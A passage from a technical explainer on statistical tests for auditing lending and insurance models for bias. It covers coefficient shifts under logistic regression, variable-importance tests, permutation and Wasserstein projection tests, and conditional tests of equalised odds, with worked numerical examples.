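The reduced model, which omits S, can fit only the average probabilities, 0.500 and 0.611. Their log odds are 0 and 0.45, so the reduced model's coefficient is 0.45 and the coefficient shift is −0.55.

The coefficient shrinks because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. Most of these applicants are on the flatter parts, where a guarantor raises the chance of approval by 15 percentage points in one group and 7 in the other, or 11 on average. The average chances of approval across the two groups lie near the middle of the curve, where an 11-point rise corresponds to an increase of only 0.45 in the log-odds.

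Statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible* for this reason. *Making apples from oranges* points out that it changes this way even in an ideal randomised trial, however large the sample. CryptoCredit's version of W understates the significance of shifts, but with 1,000 applicants it would still be about 5.4 here, so an auditor using it would flag the guarantor as a proxy for S.

The distortion is smaller when the groups are more alike. In a similar case in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), the groups' log odds are 2 apart instead of 4, and the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.79. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), non-collapsibility pulls an estimate towards zero but never past it, and a large change requires both a strong effect and large differences in risk between the groups. A coefficient that changes sign when S enters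 the model therefore needs another explanation.

Adding S to the guarantor model also raises the standard error on X from 0.13 to 0.20, but X's z statistic still rises from 3.5 to 5.0 because its coefficient grows proportionally more. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports that this combination of lower precision and higher power once discouraged researchers from adjusting logistic models at all.

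### The Karlson-Holm-Breen method

Williams and Jorgensen (2023), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, explain the same problem as a change of units. Logistic regression can be treated as a linear model of an unobserved score, with approval whenever the score is above zero. The score has no natural units, so the model sets its residual variance to π²/3, about 3.29. Adding S explains more of the score, but the residual variance is fixed at that value, so the score's scale expands and the coefficients are scaled up with it.

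Rescaling can also hide a real change. Williams and Jorgensen use logistic regression to model the votes of 1,372 Americans in the 2008 presidential election. The coefficient on being white was −2.32 with no other predictors and shrank by 8 per cent, to −2.13, after they added age, income and feelings about George W. Bush and feminists. In a linear regression on the same data, it shrank by 39 per cent.

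Karlson, Holm and Breen, in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Same-sample Nested Models Using Logit and Probit*, proposed a remedy that keeps the scale constant. The auditor regresses S on X with ordinary least squares and keeps the residual R, the part of S that X does not predict linearly. The comparison model then uses X and R instead of X alone. Since S = a + dX + R, the full model can be rewritten as

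log odds = b₀ + b₁X + gS = (b₀ + ga) + (b₁ + gd)X + gR

The two versions make identical predictions, so their coefficients are in the same units. The coefficient on X differs between them by gd, a product of the same form as the linear shift. In the guarantor example d is zero, and the coefficient is 1 in both versions.

Now suppose that the full model stays the same, but S is 1 for 59 per cent of applicants with a guarantor and 41 per cent of those without, so d is 0.18.

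| | S unrelated to X | S related to X |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on X, full model | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient on X, reduced model | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Coefficient on X, Karlson-Holm-Breen comparison model | 1 | 1.72 |
| Average marginal effect, full model | 11.1 points | 11.1 points |
| Average marginal effect, reduced model | 11.1 points | 24.1 points |

The ordinary comparison gets both cases wrong. In the first, where there is no proxy, it shows a large shift, while the Karlson-Holm-Breen shift is 0. In the second, where there is a proxy, it shows almost no shift because the proxy effect and the rescaling cancel out, while the Karlson-Holm-Breen shift is 0.72. A similar cancellation may have contributed to CryptoCredit's small logistic shifts. In the election data, the Karlson-Holm-Breen shift is 39 per cent, in line with the linear regression.

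The usual standard error for this shift comes from the same approximation as the Sobel test, so the test is again too conservative when d and g are both close to zero. An auditor who adds race, then age, then sex may prefer the version in Breen, Karlson and Holm's *A note on a reformulation of the KHB method*, which gives the same estimates and makes it easier to compare a series of models.

### Average marginal effects

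The coefficient of 1.72 comes from a model that no bank would use, since calculating R requires S. An auditor who wants to describe the reduced model can compare *average marginal effects*. The auditor predicts each applicant's probability of approval with and without a guarantor, then averages the differences. In the second case, leaving out S raises the apparent benefit of a guarantor from 11.1 to 24.1 percentage points. A manager or judge can understand that more easily than a change in log odds. Williams and Jorgensen caution that when the feature is continuous, marginal effects can change a little even without any proxy, though usually much less than logistic coefficients do.

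Ratios of probabilities also avoid the problem. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) shows that when investigators compare people who have a disease with a sample of controls, the way they choose the controls determines which ratio they estimate. Similarly, an auditor who compares a bank's refused applications with a sample of approved ones gets an odds ratio, which is non-collapsible. If the auditor samples from all applications instead, the same calculation estimates the ratio of refusal probabilities, which is collapsible.

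### Importance without coefficients

A tree ensemble or neural network has no coefficient on postcode to compare. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, measure instead how much worse the best possible predictions become without a feature. For a sensitive attribute, the importance is

ψ = V(best predictor from X and S) − V(best predictor from X alone)

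where V is a measure of how well a predictor performs. It could be accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, or R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. "Best" means best among practically all functions of the inputs, so ψ describes the population and not any firm's model.

In the earlier linear example with 1,000 borrowers and a correlation of 0.5 between the feature and S, the importance measured by R² is

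ψ = γ² × Var(S given X) / Var(Y) = 0.01 × 0.75 / 1.13 = 0.0066

Knowing S would explain another two thirds of one per cent of the variation in missed payments.

Accuracy is a risky choice of V. If 5 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other default, the most accurate classifier predicts that everybody will repay, whether or not it uses S. The importance of S is therefore zero, even though one group defaults twice as often as the other. With R², the importance is zero only if the expected outcome given X is the same for every value of S.

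To estimate ψ, the auditor trains one flexible model on X and S and another on X alone. The estimate is then the difference in the proportion classified correctly, or for R²,

ψ̂ = (mean squared error without S − mean squared error with S) / variance of Y

A flexible model can partly memorise its training data, so its accuracy on the same people overstates its accuracy on new ones. To avoid this, the auditor can use *cross-fitting*, which means dividing the data into, say, five parts, training both models on four of them, evaluating them on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used once for evaluation. In Williamson and colleagues' simulations, 95 per cent intervals based on random forests reached the correct coverage as the sample grew only with cross-fitting.

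The interval has the Wald form, ψ̂ ± 1.96 × τ̂/√n, where τ̂ is the standard deviation of each person's contribution to the estimate. When accuracy is the performance measure, a person contributes 1 if only the full model classifies them correctly, −1 if only the reduced model does, and 0 otherwise. If, among 10,000 applicants, only the full model classifies 300 correctly and only the reduced model classifies another 200 correctly, the estimated importance is 1 percentage point, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.44 percentage points.

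This formula ignores the error in the trained models, which only approximate the best predictors. That is acceptable in large samples because V reaches its maximum at the best predictor and is flat there, so a small error in the predictions lowers V by only about the square of the error. The squared error must still shrink faster than the width of the interval, which shrinks like 1/√n, so the error itself must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The error may shrink too slowly for a model with many inputs and little structure to exploit.

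### Testing for zero importance

The interval is valid only if ψ is above zero. If S adds nothing, the best predictor with S is the same function as the best predictor without it, so everyone's true contribution is zero, and so is τ. In practice the trained models differ slightly, and the auditor divides one small training error by another. Williamson and colleagues warn that the Wald test may then reject too often or almost never, depending on how the auditor trains the models. In the linear case ψ is proportional to γ², so this is again a test of θ² = 0 instead of θ = 0.

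Their solution is *sample-splitting*. The auditor estimates the full model's performance on one half of the people and the reduced model's on the other half. The two estimates now have independent errors, so their difference has a positive variance even if the true importance is zero. The test statistic is

t = (V̂ full − V̂ reduced − β) / √(η̂²/n₁ + η̂ₛ²/n₂)

where η̂ and η̂ₛ are the standard deviations of one person's contribution to each performance estimate, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two halves. Because ψ cannot be negative, the test is one-sided, and the auditor rejects at the 5 per cent level if t exceeds 1.645. Setting β to zero tests whether S has any importance. Setting it to a small positive number tests whether S has more importance than the auditor is willing to disregard. The method breaks down if nothing in the data, including S, predicts the outcome.

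Splitting greatly reduces power. When both models are tested on the same applicants, most of the chance error cancels, as it did for coefficient shifts, and splitting removes this cancellation by design. Suppose the models are right about 85 and 84 per cent of the same 10,000 applicants as before. Testing both models on all of them gives a standard error of 0.22 points for the difference and a z of 4.5, while testing them on separate halves gives a standard error of 0.72 points and a z of 1.4, which is not significant.

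The split test does much worse in the linear example. With 1,000 borrowers, the test of S's coefficient has 78 per cent power. If the variables are normally distributed, the split test using R² has about 7 per cent power, hardly more than its false-positive rate, and would need around 200,000 borrowers to reach 80 per cent.

The split test's performance varies across published simulations. Williamson and colleagues tested it with four independent features, two of them strong predictors, and between 100 and 4,000 observations. With cross-fitting, it kept the false rejection rate at the nominal level and had high power. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, used 100 correlated features and found that it had little power and needed a large sample to control false rejections. A lender's data are probably more like those in the second simulation.

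### Leave-one-covariate-out inference

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced a related method, *leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO) inference. The auditor trains a model on part of the data, retrains it on the same part without S, and compares the two models on new people. For each new person,

Δ = |Y − prediction without S| − |Y − prediction with S|

A positive Δ means the model with S came closer. The auditor can test whether the median Δ is zero with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one of the options that *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) attributes to the original paper. This test ranks the differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones tend to rank higher.

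LOCO inference in this sense compares two particular fitted models. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) defines its target with the training data held constant, so the answer could change if the bank had trained on other borrowers. The models don't have to be close to the best possible, and the variance of Δ is positive as long as their predictions differ. But the null hypothesis can be false even if S is useless, because the full model may happen to have trained slightly better, and a large enough test set will detect that difference.

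LOCO suits a bank deciding whether to replace one model with another. If a regulator wants to know whether race predicts repayment beyond the permitted features, Williamson and colleagues' ψ is the relevant quantity. Several recent papers use the name "LOCO" loosely, applying it to estimates of ψ as well.

### Newer tests

Much of the recent work tries to recover the power that sample-splitting loses. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025) compares LOCO, as an estimate of ψ, with the *generalised covariance measure*. For the latter, an auditor trains one model to predict Y from the features and another to predict S from the features, then multiplies the two residuals for each person. Under the null hypothesis that S adds no information about Y beyond the features, the products average zero but their variance does not vanish,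 so an ordinary z-test works without splitting.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that this measure is more efficient than LOCO whenever the true model is linear. Their formulas give these typical z statistics for the linear example with 1,000 borrowers, shown alongside those for the two tests already described.

| Test | Typical z |
|---|---|
| Coefficient on S | 2.74 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 2.72 |
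| Difference in squared error, same people | 1.37 |
| Difference in R², separate halves | 0.18 |

The third row only indicates the strength of the signal, since that statistic has no normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

The covariance measure can miss some kinds of dependence. Zheng and Raskutti give the example Y = X² + noise with X symmetric around zero, where the covariance is zero even though Y clearly depends on X. Age can behave like this in car insurance if both the youngest and the oldest drivers have more accidents. With a yes-or-no attribute, the measure can miss an effect that raises predicted risk for some people and lowers it for others. An auditor can partly guard against this by also testing transformations of S, such as the square of age.

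Other tests keep the trained full model fixed and change the values of S. One, from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, replaces each person's S with a random value that is plausible given their features. If the real value adds no information beyond the features, the model should do about as well with the random one. A Wilcoxon test compares the two sets of errors. The test's false-positive rate can exceed its nominal level by at most the distance between the true distribution of S given the features and the auditor's estimate of it. The test still requires data that were not used to train the model.

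*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) removes that requirement by comparing two fake versions of S, one generated from the features alone and the other from the features and the outcome. If S is independent of Y given X, the outcome adds no information about S, so the two fakes have the same distribution. Overfitting then affects both equally, and the auditor can use all the data for both training and testing. In simulations with 300 observations and 50 features, the method had more power than a comparable test that splits the data. The guarantee is exact only if the auditor knows the expected value of S given the other variables. If that value is estimated, part of the argument is still a conjecture.

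Retraining a large network also takes a lot of computation. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a penalised logistic regression to adjust the trained network so that it approximates one trained without the feature. The importance measure is still a difference between two best predictors, however, and the variance of that difference vanishes when importance is zero.

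### What zero importance means

If ψ is zero when measured by R², S does not improve predictions of Y once X is known. The predictions can still differ widely between groups, as in the earlier example where only income mattered.

Strong proxies also bring the importance of S closer to zero. The formula for the linear case contains the variance of S given X, which is small if the features predict S well. Raising the correlation between the feature and S from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the importance from 0.0066 to 0.0008, although the coefficient shift almost doubles. If the features determined S exactly, its importance would be zero however much it affected repayment. A firm with detailed browsing histories could pass this test because its data already predict race almost exactly. An auditor should report how well the features predict S alongside any estimate of ψ.

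ψ also does not measure how a firm's own model behaves. A badly trained model might penalise minority applicants for no predictive gain, and ψ would still be zero because the best possible predictor does not penalise them. ψ can also be positive when a firm charges everybody the same price.

### Differences from retraining

Least squares gives the same coefficients every time it is run on the same data, but many machine-learning methods can produce a different model on each run. A neural network starts from random weights and usually processes the training examples in random order, while a random forest draws random samples of people and features for each tree. A number called the *seed* controls these draws. Two models with the same inputs but different seeds will make somewhat different predictions, so a difference between a full model and a reduced model may come from this randomness rather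 than from S.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that the errors of separately trained models fail to cancel because training may settle on different solutions and because models with different numbers of inputs have different error distributions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) added an artificial feature to real data. The feature was useless for prediction but had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features. Retraining without this feature often gave it a non-zero importance, although its true importance was zero.

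Using the same seed for both models makes the audit reproducible, but the result may still depend on which seed was chosen. A network with an extra input has extra weights, so the same seed can give the two models quite different starting points.

The simplest way to measure this variation is to train each model several times with different seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across seeds, two runs of the same model will differ by more than 1.1 points about one time in twenty. A 0.4-point advantage for the full model over the reduced model, based on a single run of each, could therefore easily come from the choice of seeds. If the average gap is still 0.4 points after ten runs of each model, it is 2.2 standard errors from zero.

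Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual decisions. An auditor can measure the share of applicants who get a different decision from two runs of the reduced model, and compare it with the share who get a different decision when S is added. If the figures are 4 and 5 per cent, most of the changes that seem to come from S would probably have happened without it.

Running more seeds does not address the sampling error in the bank's data, because every run uses the same borrowers. To capture variation from both the sample and the seed, the auditor can draw a new bootstrap sample of borrowers and change the seed for each pair of runs. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate varies, but this procedure does not make the estimate normally distributed under the null hypothesis.

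The *conditional randomisation test*, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Candès and others, includes retraining as part of the test. The auditor estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group from their features and uses it to generate 99 fake versions of S. The auditor then trains 100 models, one with the real S and 99 with the fakes, each with a new random seed. If S adds nothing, the model with the real S is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If it ranks first, the p-value is 0.01.

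Every model in this comparison has the same number of inputs, and randomness in training affects them all alike, so neither factor can produce a spurious difference. The test requires a hundred rounds of training, which is easy for a small tree ensemble but infeasible for a very large network. The p-value is exact only if the estimated probabilities are right. If the features reveal race in a way that the auditor's model of S misses, the fakes will resemble the real attribute less than they should, and the test may reject even when race has no predictive value of its own.

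## Testing the predictions themselves

An outside auditor often has only a list of people with each person's group, the finished model's prediction for them and perhaps their eventual outcome. This is enough to test any kind of model for demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and equalised odds. The list should exclude people in the training data, since the model may have memorised their outcomes.

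### Comparing two approval rates

Suppose a bank's model approves 200 of 400 majority applicants and 40 of 100 minority applicants, a gap of 0.10. An approval rate of p among n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate groups add up:

0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.4 × 0.6/100 = 0.003025

The standard error is 0.055, so z is 1.82 and the p-value is 0.07. The auditor does not reject demographic parity at the 5 per cent level, although the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 20.8 percentage points.

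This Wald test estimates each group's variance from its own approval rate. Under the null hypothesis, the rates are equal, so the auditor can instead use the overall rate, 240/500 = 0.48, for both groups. The variance becomes 0.48 × 0.52 × (1/400 + 1/100) = 0.00312 and z falls to 1.79. The chi-squared test of independence compares the four counts of approvals and refusals with the counts expected at the overall rate. Its statistic is 3.21 here and always equals the square of the pooled z, so the two are the same test.

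Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value without the normal approximation. It takes the 240 approvals as given and finds the probability that a random allocation of them among the 500 applicants would give the minority 40 or fewer, which is 4.6 per cent. A two-sided test must also count outcomes in the opposite direction, and there are two conventions for choosing them. Software usually adds every outcome that is no more probable than the observed one. The mirror-image outcome, 56 minority approvals, is more probable by less than a tenth of one per cent, so this rule excludes it and gives a p-value of 0.075. The other convention counts every gap of at least ten percentage points in either direction, which includes that outcome and gives 0.093.

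A *permutation test* shuffles the group labels thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This is the same random assignment as before, so the p-value in this example approaches 0.093 as the number of shuffles grows.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Wald, separate variances | 0.069 |
| Pooled z, or chi-squared | 0.073 |
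| Fisher, outcomes no more probable than the observed one | 0.075 |
| Fisher or permutation, gaps of ten points or more | 0.093 |

The tests agree at the 5 per cent level, but they would disagree if the gap were slightly larger, so the auditor should choose one in advance.

### When shuffling goes wrong

Permutation tests are popular because they work for any measure of performance and need no variance formula. But shuffling the group labels assumes that group membership is unrelated to everything else in the data. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, call this the "sharp" null hypothesis and contrast it with the "weak" null hypothesis that a single metric is equal across groups. The two are equivalent for approval rates, because one number describes the whole distribution of a yes-or-no decision, but not for most other metrics.

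They simulated a classifier with the same false-negative rate in two groups of 200 people. In the bank's terms, 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are good borrowers, and the model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the good borrowers in each. The first group has about 160 good borrowers and the second about 40, so the true variance of the gap in error rates is

0.1 × 0.9 × (1/160 + 1/40) = 0.0028

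Shuffling the labels leaves about 100 good borrowers in each group, which gives a variance of only 0.0018. The permutation test therefore rejects when the gap exceeds about 8.3 percentage points, or 1.57 true standard errors. At the nominal 5 per cent level, it should reject a true hypothesis about 12 per cent of the time. It did so in 12.2 per cent of 10,000 simulations.

The remedy is to *studentise* the gap, or divide it by its estimated standard error, in both the real data and every shuffle. The shuffled and real statistics then have the same distribution in large samples. Studentising reduced false rejections to 4.9 per cent, while a basic bootstrap without it still gave 10.8 per cent. DiCiccio and colleagues also discuss shuffling labels only among people with the same outcome. For a false-negative rate, this means comparing two proportions among good borrowers, so the permutation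 test is again exact.

Comparing average scores has the same problem. In the earlier example with 900 majority borrowers and 100 minority borrowers whose scores vary more, shuffling reproduces the pooled variance of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.091. A permutation test of equal averages would falsely reject about 36 per cent of the time.

DiCiccio and colleagues found this mistake in FairTest, an open-source auditing package that shuffles labels to test whether a model's errors correlate with an attribute. In one simulation, the errors varied more at some values of the attribute but were not correlated with it. FairTest rejected the null hypothesis 75 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the studentised version of the test. In another simulation, FairTest rejected only 1 per cent of the time, although an auditor looking for any dependence would have wanted a rejection.

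### Equal averages and equal distributions

Suppose the predicted number of missed payments follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 4 in each but a standard deviation of 1 in the majority and 2 in the minority. A test of equal averages does not check for this difference in spread. But if the bank refuses everyone with a prediction above 6, it refuses 2.3 per cent of the majority and 15.9 per cent of the minority.

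The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares whole distributions. For every possible score m, the auditor calculates the share of each group with a score of m or less, and takes the largest difference, D. In this example the largest difference is at a score of 5.36, which 91.3 per cent of the majority and 75.2 per cent of the minority do not exceed, so D is 0.161. With 400 and 100 people, the 5 per cent threshold is approximately

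1.36 × √(1/400 + 1/100) = 0.152

A sample that matched the two curves exactly would therefore have a p-value of about 0.03. Shuffling simulates the null hypothesis here, that the distributions are identical, so a permutation test of D needs no correction. The permutation test is also better when many people share the same score, because the textbook threshold is then too high.

D is insensitive to differences at the extremes, where the shares in both groups are close to 0 or 1. If 2 per cent of the majority and 8 per cent of the minority have scores above the bank's cut-off, the difference there is 0.06, far below 0.152, but the two-proportion Wald test at that cut-off has a p-value of 0.03. An auditor who knows the cut-off should therefore test the decisions directly. D is better suited to prices, or to scores that different users will apply different cut-offs to.

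### Projecting the data onto a fair distribution

Another family of tests measures how much the data would have to change for the model to be fair. These tests use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much data moves and how far. The auditor takes a sample of people's features, groups and outcomes, and finds the closest distribution under which the model meets the chosen fairness criterion. This is called *projecting* the sample onto the set of such distributions, and the distance is the test statistic. The model and everyone's group and outcome stay fixed, so only the features can move.

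In *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (2021), Si, Murthy and colleagues developed a version for yes-or-no decisions. A person's decision changes only if their features cross the model's decision boundary, so the plan that changes the data least moves a few people already close to it.

Suppose the bank approves everyone above a cut-off on a points scale. One refused minority applicant is 0.5 points below the cut-off, another is 1.5 points below, another 2.5, and so on. Four approved majority applicants are at each of the same distances above it. Approving one more minority applicant narrows the gap in approval rates by 1 percentage point, and refusing one more majority applicant narrows it by 0.25. Moving eight minority applicants up by a total of 32 points and eight majority applicants down by a total of 8 points closes the gap of 10 percentage points with the least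 total movement. Both approval rates are then 48 per cent.

The test statistic is the total distance, 40 points. Under the null hypothesis, its distribution in large samples is that of a multiple of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The formula for this multiple depends on how many people are close to the boundary, and gives 12.1 here. The 5 per cent threshold is therefore 12.1 × 3.84, or about 46 points, so the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis.

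Dividing 40 by 12.1 gives 3.31, the square of the simple Wald test's z of 1.82. The two values match because, with a single criterion and a large sample, the distance is proportional to the squared gap, and the threshold contains the same constant of proportionality. The projection test should therefore lead to nearly the same conclusions as an ordinary comparison of two rates.

The published results fit this. Si and colleagues trained a standard classifier and one designed to be fair on 1,000 random splits of three datasets. They tested for *equal opportunity*, the half of equalised odds that concerns people with the favourable outcome. They compared their test with Welch's test, which compares two groups' averages using a separate variance for each group. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level.

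| Dataset | Standard classifier: projection | Standard classifier: Welch | Fair classifier: projection | Fair classifier: Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68.4% | 76.1% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Drug | 30.1% | 35.5% | 21.6% | 23.0% |

Projection can also test both halves of equalised odds at once, which Welch's test cannot. But an auditor can do that more simply by adding two chi-squared statistics, as shown below. Si and colleagues also allow a tolerance, so the test rejects only on evidence that the gap in one direction exceeds that tolerance.

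*A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first test of this kind, which checks whether a logistic regression's average score is the same across groups among people with the same outcome. In simulations of a fair model, the test at a nominal 5 per cent level rejected fairness 0.7 per cent of the time with 100 people, 4.3 per cent with 500 and 4.1 per cent with 1,000. It is therefore much too conservative in small samples.

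Groups with nearly equal average scores can receive very different decisions. If every majority applicant scores 0.51, every minority applicant scores 0.49 and the cut-off is 0.5, the averages differ by 0.02 and the approval rates by 100 percentage points. The two tests gave different results on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by American defendants. Taskesen and colleagues found that a model passed their test once a strong enough penalty had shrunk its coefficients, while Si and colleagues found that a similar model kept failing theirs. Si and colleagues suggest that shrinkage pulls all scores towards 0.5 without changing any decision. This can't fully explain the different results, because such shrinkage reduces the gap in average scores and its standard error in the same proportion. The penalty probably also changed the relative weights of the features.

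Taskesen and colleagues warn that the test's outcome can depend on how the auditor measures distance, and say that nobody should adjust the measure to get a favourable result. For a single criterion, the risk is greatest in small samples, because in large samples the choice of measure affects the statistic and the threshold equally.

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) extends the method to models that predict a number. Its test compares average predictions or average errors, so it would miss the difference in spread described above. In simulations, the test took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for a permutation test. The permutation test had slightly more power in small samples, but the projection test had higher *specificity*, the share of true null hypotheses that a test does not reject.

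A well-calibrated 5 per cent test has a specificity of 95 per cent. Higher specificity is not necessarily an advantage, because it means the test rejects too rarely. The shortcut for linear regression may be the cause, since it sets the threshold using the average squared prediction, where the general theorem uses a variance. Adding 10 to every prediction would leave the gap and the statistic unchanged but raise the threshold.

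Li and colleagues applied the test to final grades in Portuguese schools, which run from 0 to 20. None of six models had a statistically significant gap between girls' and boys' predicted grades in mathematics, but all six did in Portuguese. Five of them predicted Portuguese grades between 0.25 and 0.38 points higher for girls. The sixth predicted grades 0.07 points lower for girls, which is too small a difference for a school to notice.

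Supporters of projection tests say the tests also explain a disparity, because the auditor can see which features had to move. Li and colleagues use this to rank the features behind a gap in predicted Boston house prices between areas with high and low air pollution. The share of "lower status" residents ranked first, contributing about ten times as much as distance to employment centres. But in a linear model with straight-line distance, the smallest adjustment moves each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so each feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its coefficient. The ranking therefore describes the pricing model and would be the same if the groups were defined by something other than pollution.

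### Comparing people who are alike

Equalised odds and conditional demographic parity require comparing similar people. The simplest method is *stratification*, dividing people into classes, testing within each class and combining the results.

Equalised odds with a yes-or-no outcome involves two classes. Suppose an auditor runs a model on 500 past borrowers whose outcomes are known. Among those who repaid, the model would approve 240 of 300 majority borrowers and 42 of 60 minority borrowers. Among those who defaulted, it would approve 30 of 100 majority borrowers and 6 of 40 minority borrowers. The Wald statistics for the two classes are 2.48 and 4.26. The classes contain different people, so the statistics are independent and their sum, 6.74, has two degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.034, so the auditor rejects equalised odds. A bank's own records are rarely this complete, because it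 learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan.

Conditional demographic parity works the same way, with a class for each combination of legitimate factors. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) uses one formula for all these criteria, which sums the chi-squared statistics of the classes, with one degree of freedom per class.

Adding squares ignores the direction of each gap. If minority applicants do worse in all five classes of a sample, with a z of 1.2 in each, the sum is 7.2 with five degrees of freedom and the p-value is 0.21. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which Hurlin and colleagues list as an alternative, combines the gaps before squaring. If the classes are similar in size, it gives a z of about 2.7 and a p-value of 0.007. It suits an auditor who expects the same group to do worse in every class, but gaps in opposite directions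 cancel.

Continuous factors such as income are harder to condition on. In the earlier example, the model predicts 10 − 0.1 × income (in thousands), so conditional demographic parity holds exactly. Within the band from 40 to 60, majority borrowers average 52 and minority borrowers 48, so their average predictions are 4.8 and 5.2. With enough borrowers, the test will reject the true hypothesis of parity because the band is too wide. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer borrowers in each.

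The auditor can instead regress the predictions on S and the legitimate factors, as Huang and Hooker did with premiums in Illinois, and test the coefficient on S. This test uses everyone's data at once, but if the regression has the wrong functional form, the coefficient on S can include part of the resulting error.

### A limit on every conditional test

No test can avoid this difficulty entirely, as Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020). If a test of whether two variables are independent given a third has a false-rejection rate of at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which they are, then its power is also at most 5 per cent against every continuous distribution in which they are not. This holds at any sample size, so such a test is no better than rejecting at random 5 per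 cent of the time.

The reason is that a continuous variable can encode unlimited information. Suppose everyone's income, recorded to many decimal places, encoded their race in the tenth decimal. A person's exact income would then determine their race, so predictions would be independent of race given income. Yet the data would look just like data in which income does not encode race and the model penalises one race. No two people share exactly the same income, so the auditor has to compare people with similar incomes, who can still differ in the tenth decimal.

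The theorem concerns continuous variables, but the problem comes from holding the legitimate factors fixed, so it remains even if S is binary. It disappears if the legitimate factors have only a few categories, because the auditor can then compare people who match on all of those factors.

Otherwise the auditor has to make an assumption. One is that average predictions and each group's share change smoothly enough with income for a model to learn both. The generalised covariance measure, described in the previous section and introduced in the same paper, then has the right false-rejection rate in large samples if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The regression makes a stronger assumption, usually that the relationship is a straight line, and has more power when that is correct. The auditor can instead assume that the distribution of S given the legitimate factors is known,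 as the conditional randomisation test in the previous section does.

### Fair dummies

*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) applies the last approach to equalised odds. Its test works for numerical outcomes, such as the number of missed payments, as well as categorical ones. The test uses *fair dummies*, artificial values of S generated from each person's outcome without using their prediction. The dummies satisfy equalised odds by construction, so the auditor can test the model by comparing the real attribute with them.

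1. Estimate the probability of belonging to each group for people with each outcome.
2. Divide the test data in two. On the first part, train a model to guess the bank's prediction from a person's outcome and group.
3. On the second part, measure how far those guesses are from the bank's predictions.
4. Replace everyone's group in the second part with a dummy drawn from the probabilities in step 1, and measure the error again. Repeat this many times.
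5. The p-value is the share of errors, counting the real one, that are no larger than the real one.

If equalised odds fails, a person's real group helps to guess the model's prediction for them, so the real error should be smaller than nearly all the dummy errors. (The inequality in step 5 of the published algorithm is reversed, which must be a slip, since it would give large p-values to unfair models.) The test has the same logic as the conditional randomisation test but does not require retraining the bank's model.

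The p-value is valid if the dummies come from the true distribution of S given the outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome, step 1 only requires estimating two proportions. With a numerical outcome, Romano and colleagues estimate how the outcome is distributed in each group, then apply Bayes' rule.

One demonstration of the test uses simulated data in which 90 per cent of people belong to one group and each group's outcome depends on a different feature. Ordinary linear regression mostly learned the majority's pattern. Its typical error was 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. A model trained with a penalty for violating equalised odds had errors of 3.35 and 3.07 and a p-value of 0.452. Much of the improvement in fairness came from worse predictions for the majority, and the overall error rose from 2.29 to 3.33. On real data about medical use and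 local crime rates, ordinary models also had small p-values, while models trained for fairness had p-values spread between 0 and 1.

### Six credit-scoring models

Hurlin and colleagues applied their chi-squared tests to a German dataset of 1,000 loans, 310 of them to women. They trained six kinds of model to predict default, first with gender among the inputs and then without it. The table shows the p-values.

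| Model | Demographic parity: with gender | Demographic parity: without gender | Equalised odds: with gender | Equalised odds: without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0003 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.67 |
| Decision tree | 0.010 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| XGBoost (a tree ensemble) | < 0.0001 | 0.097 | 0.0004 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
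| Neural network | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.17 |

All six models failed demographic parity when gender was included, but only two failed equalised odds. The failures are partly by design, since Hurlin and colleagues kept only models that used gender. Without gender, only the neural network failed demographic parity, which suggests that it combined other features into a proxy for gender.

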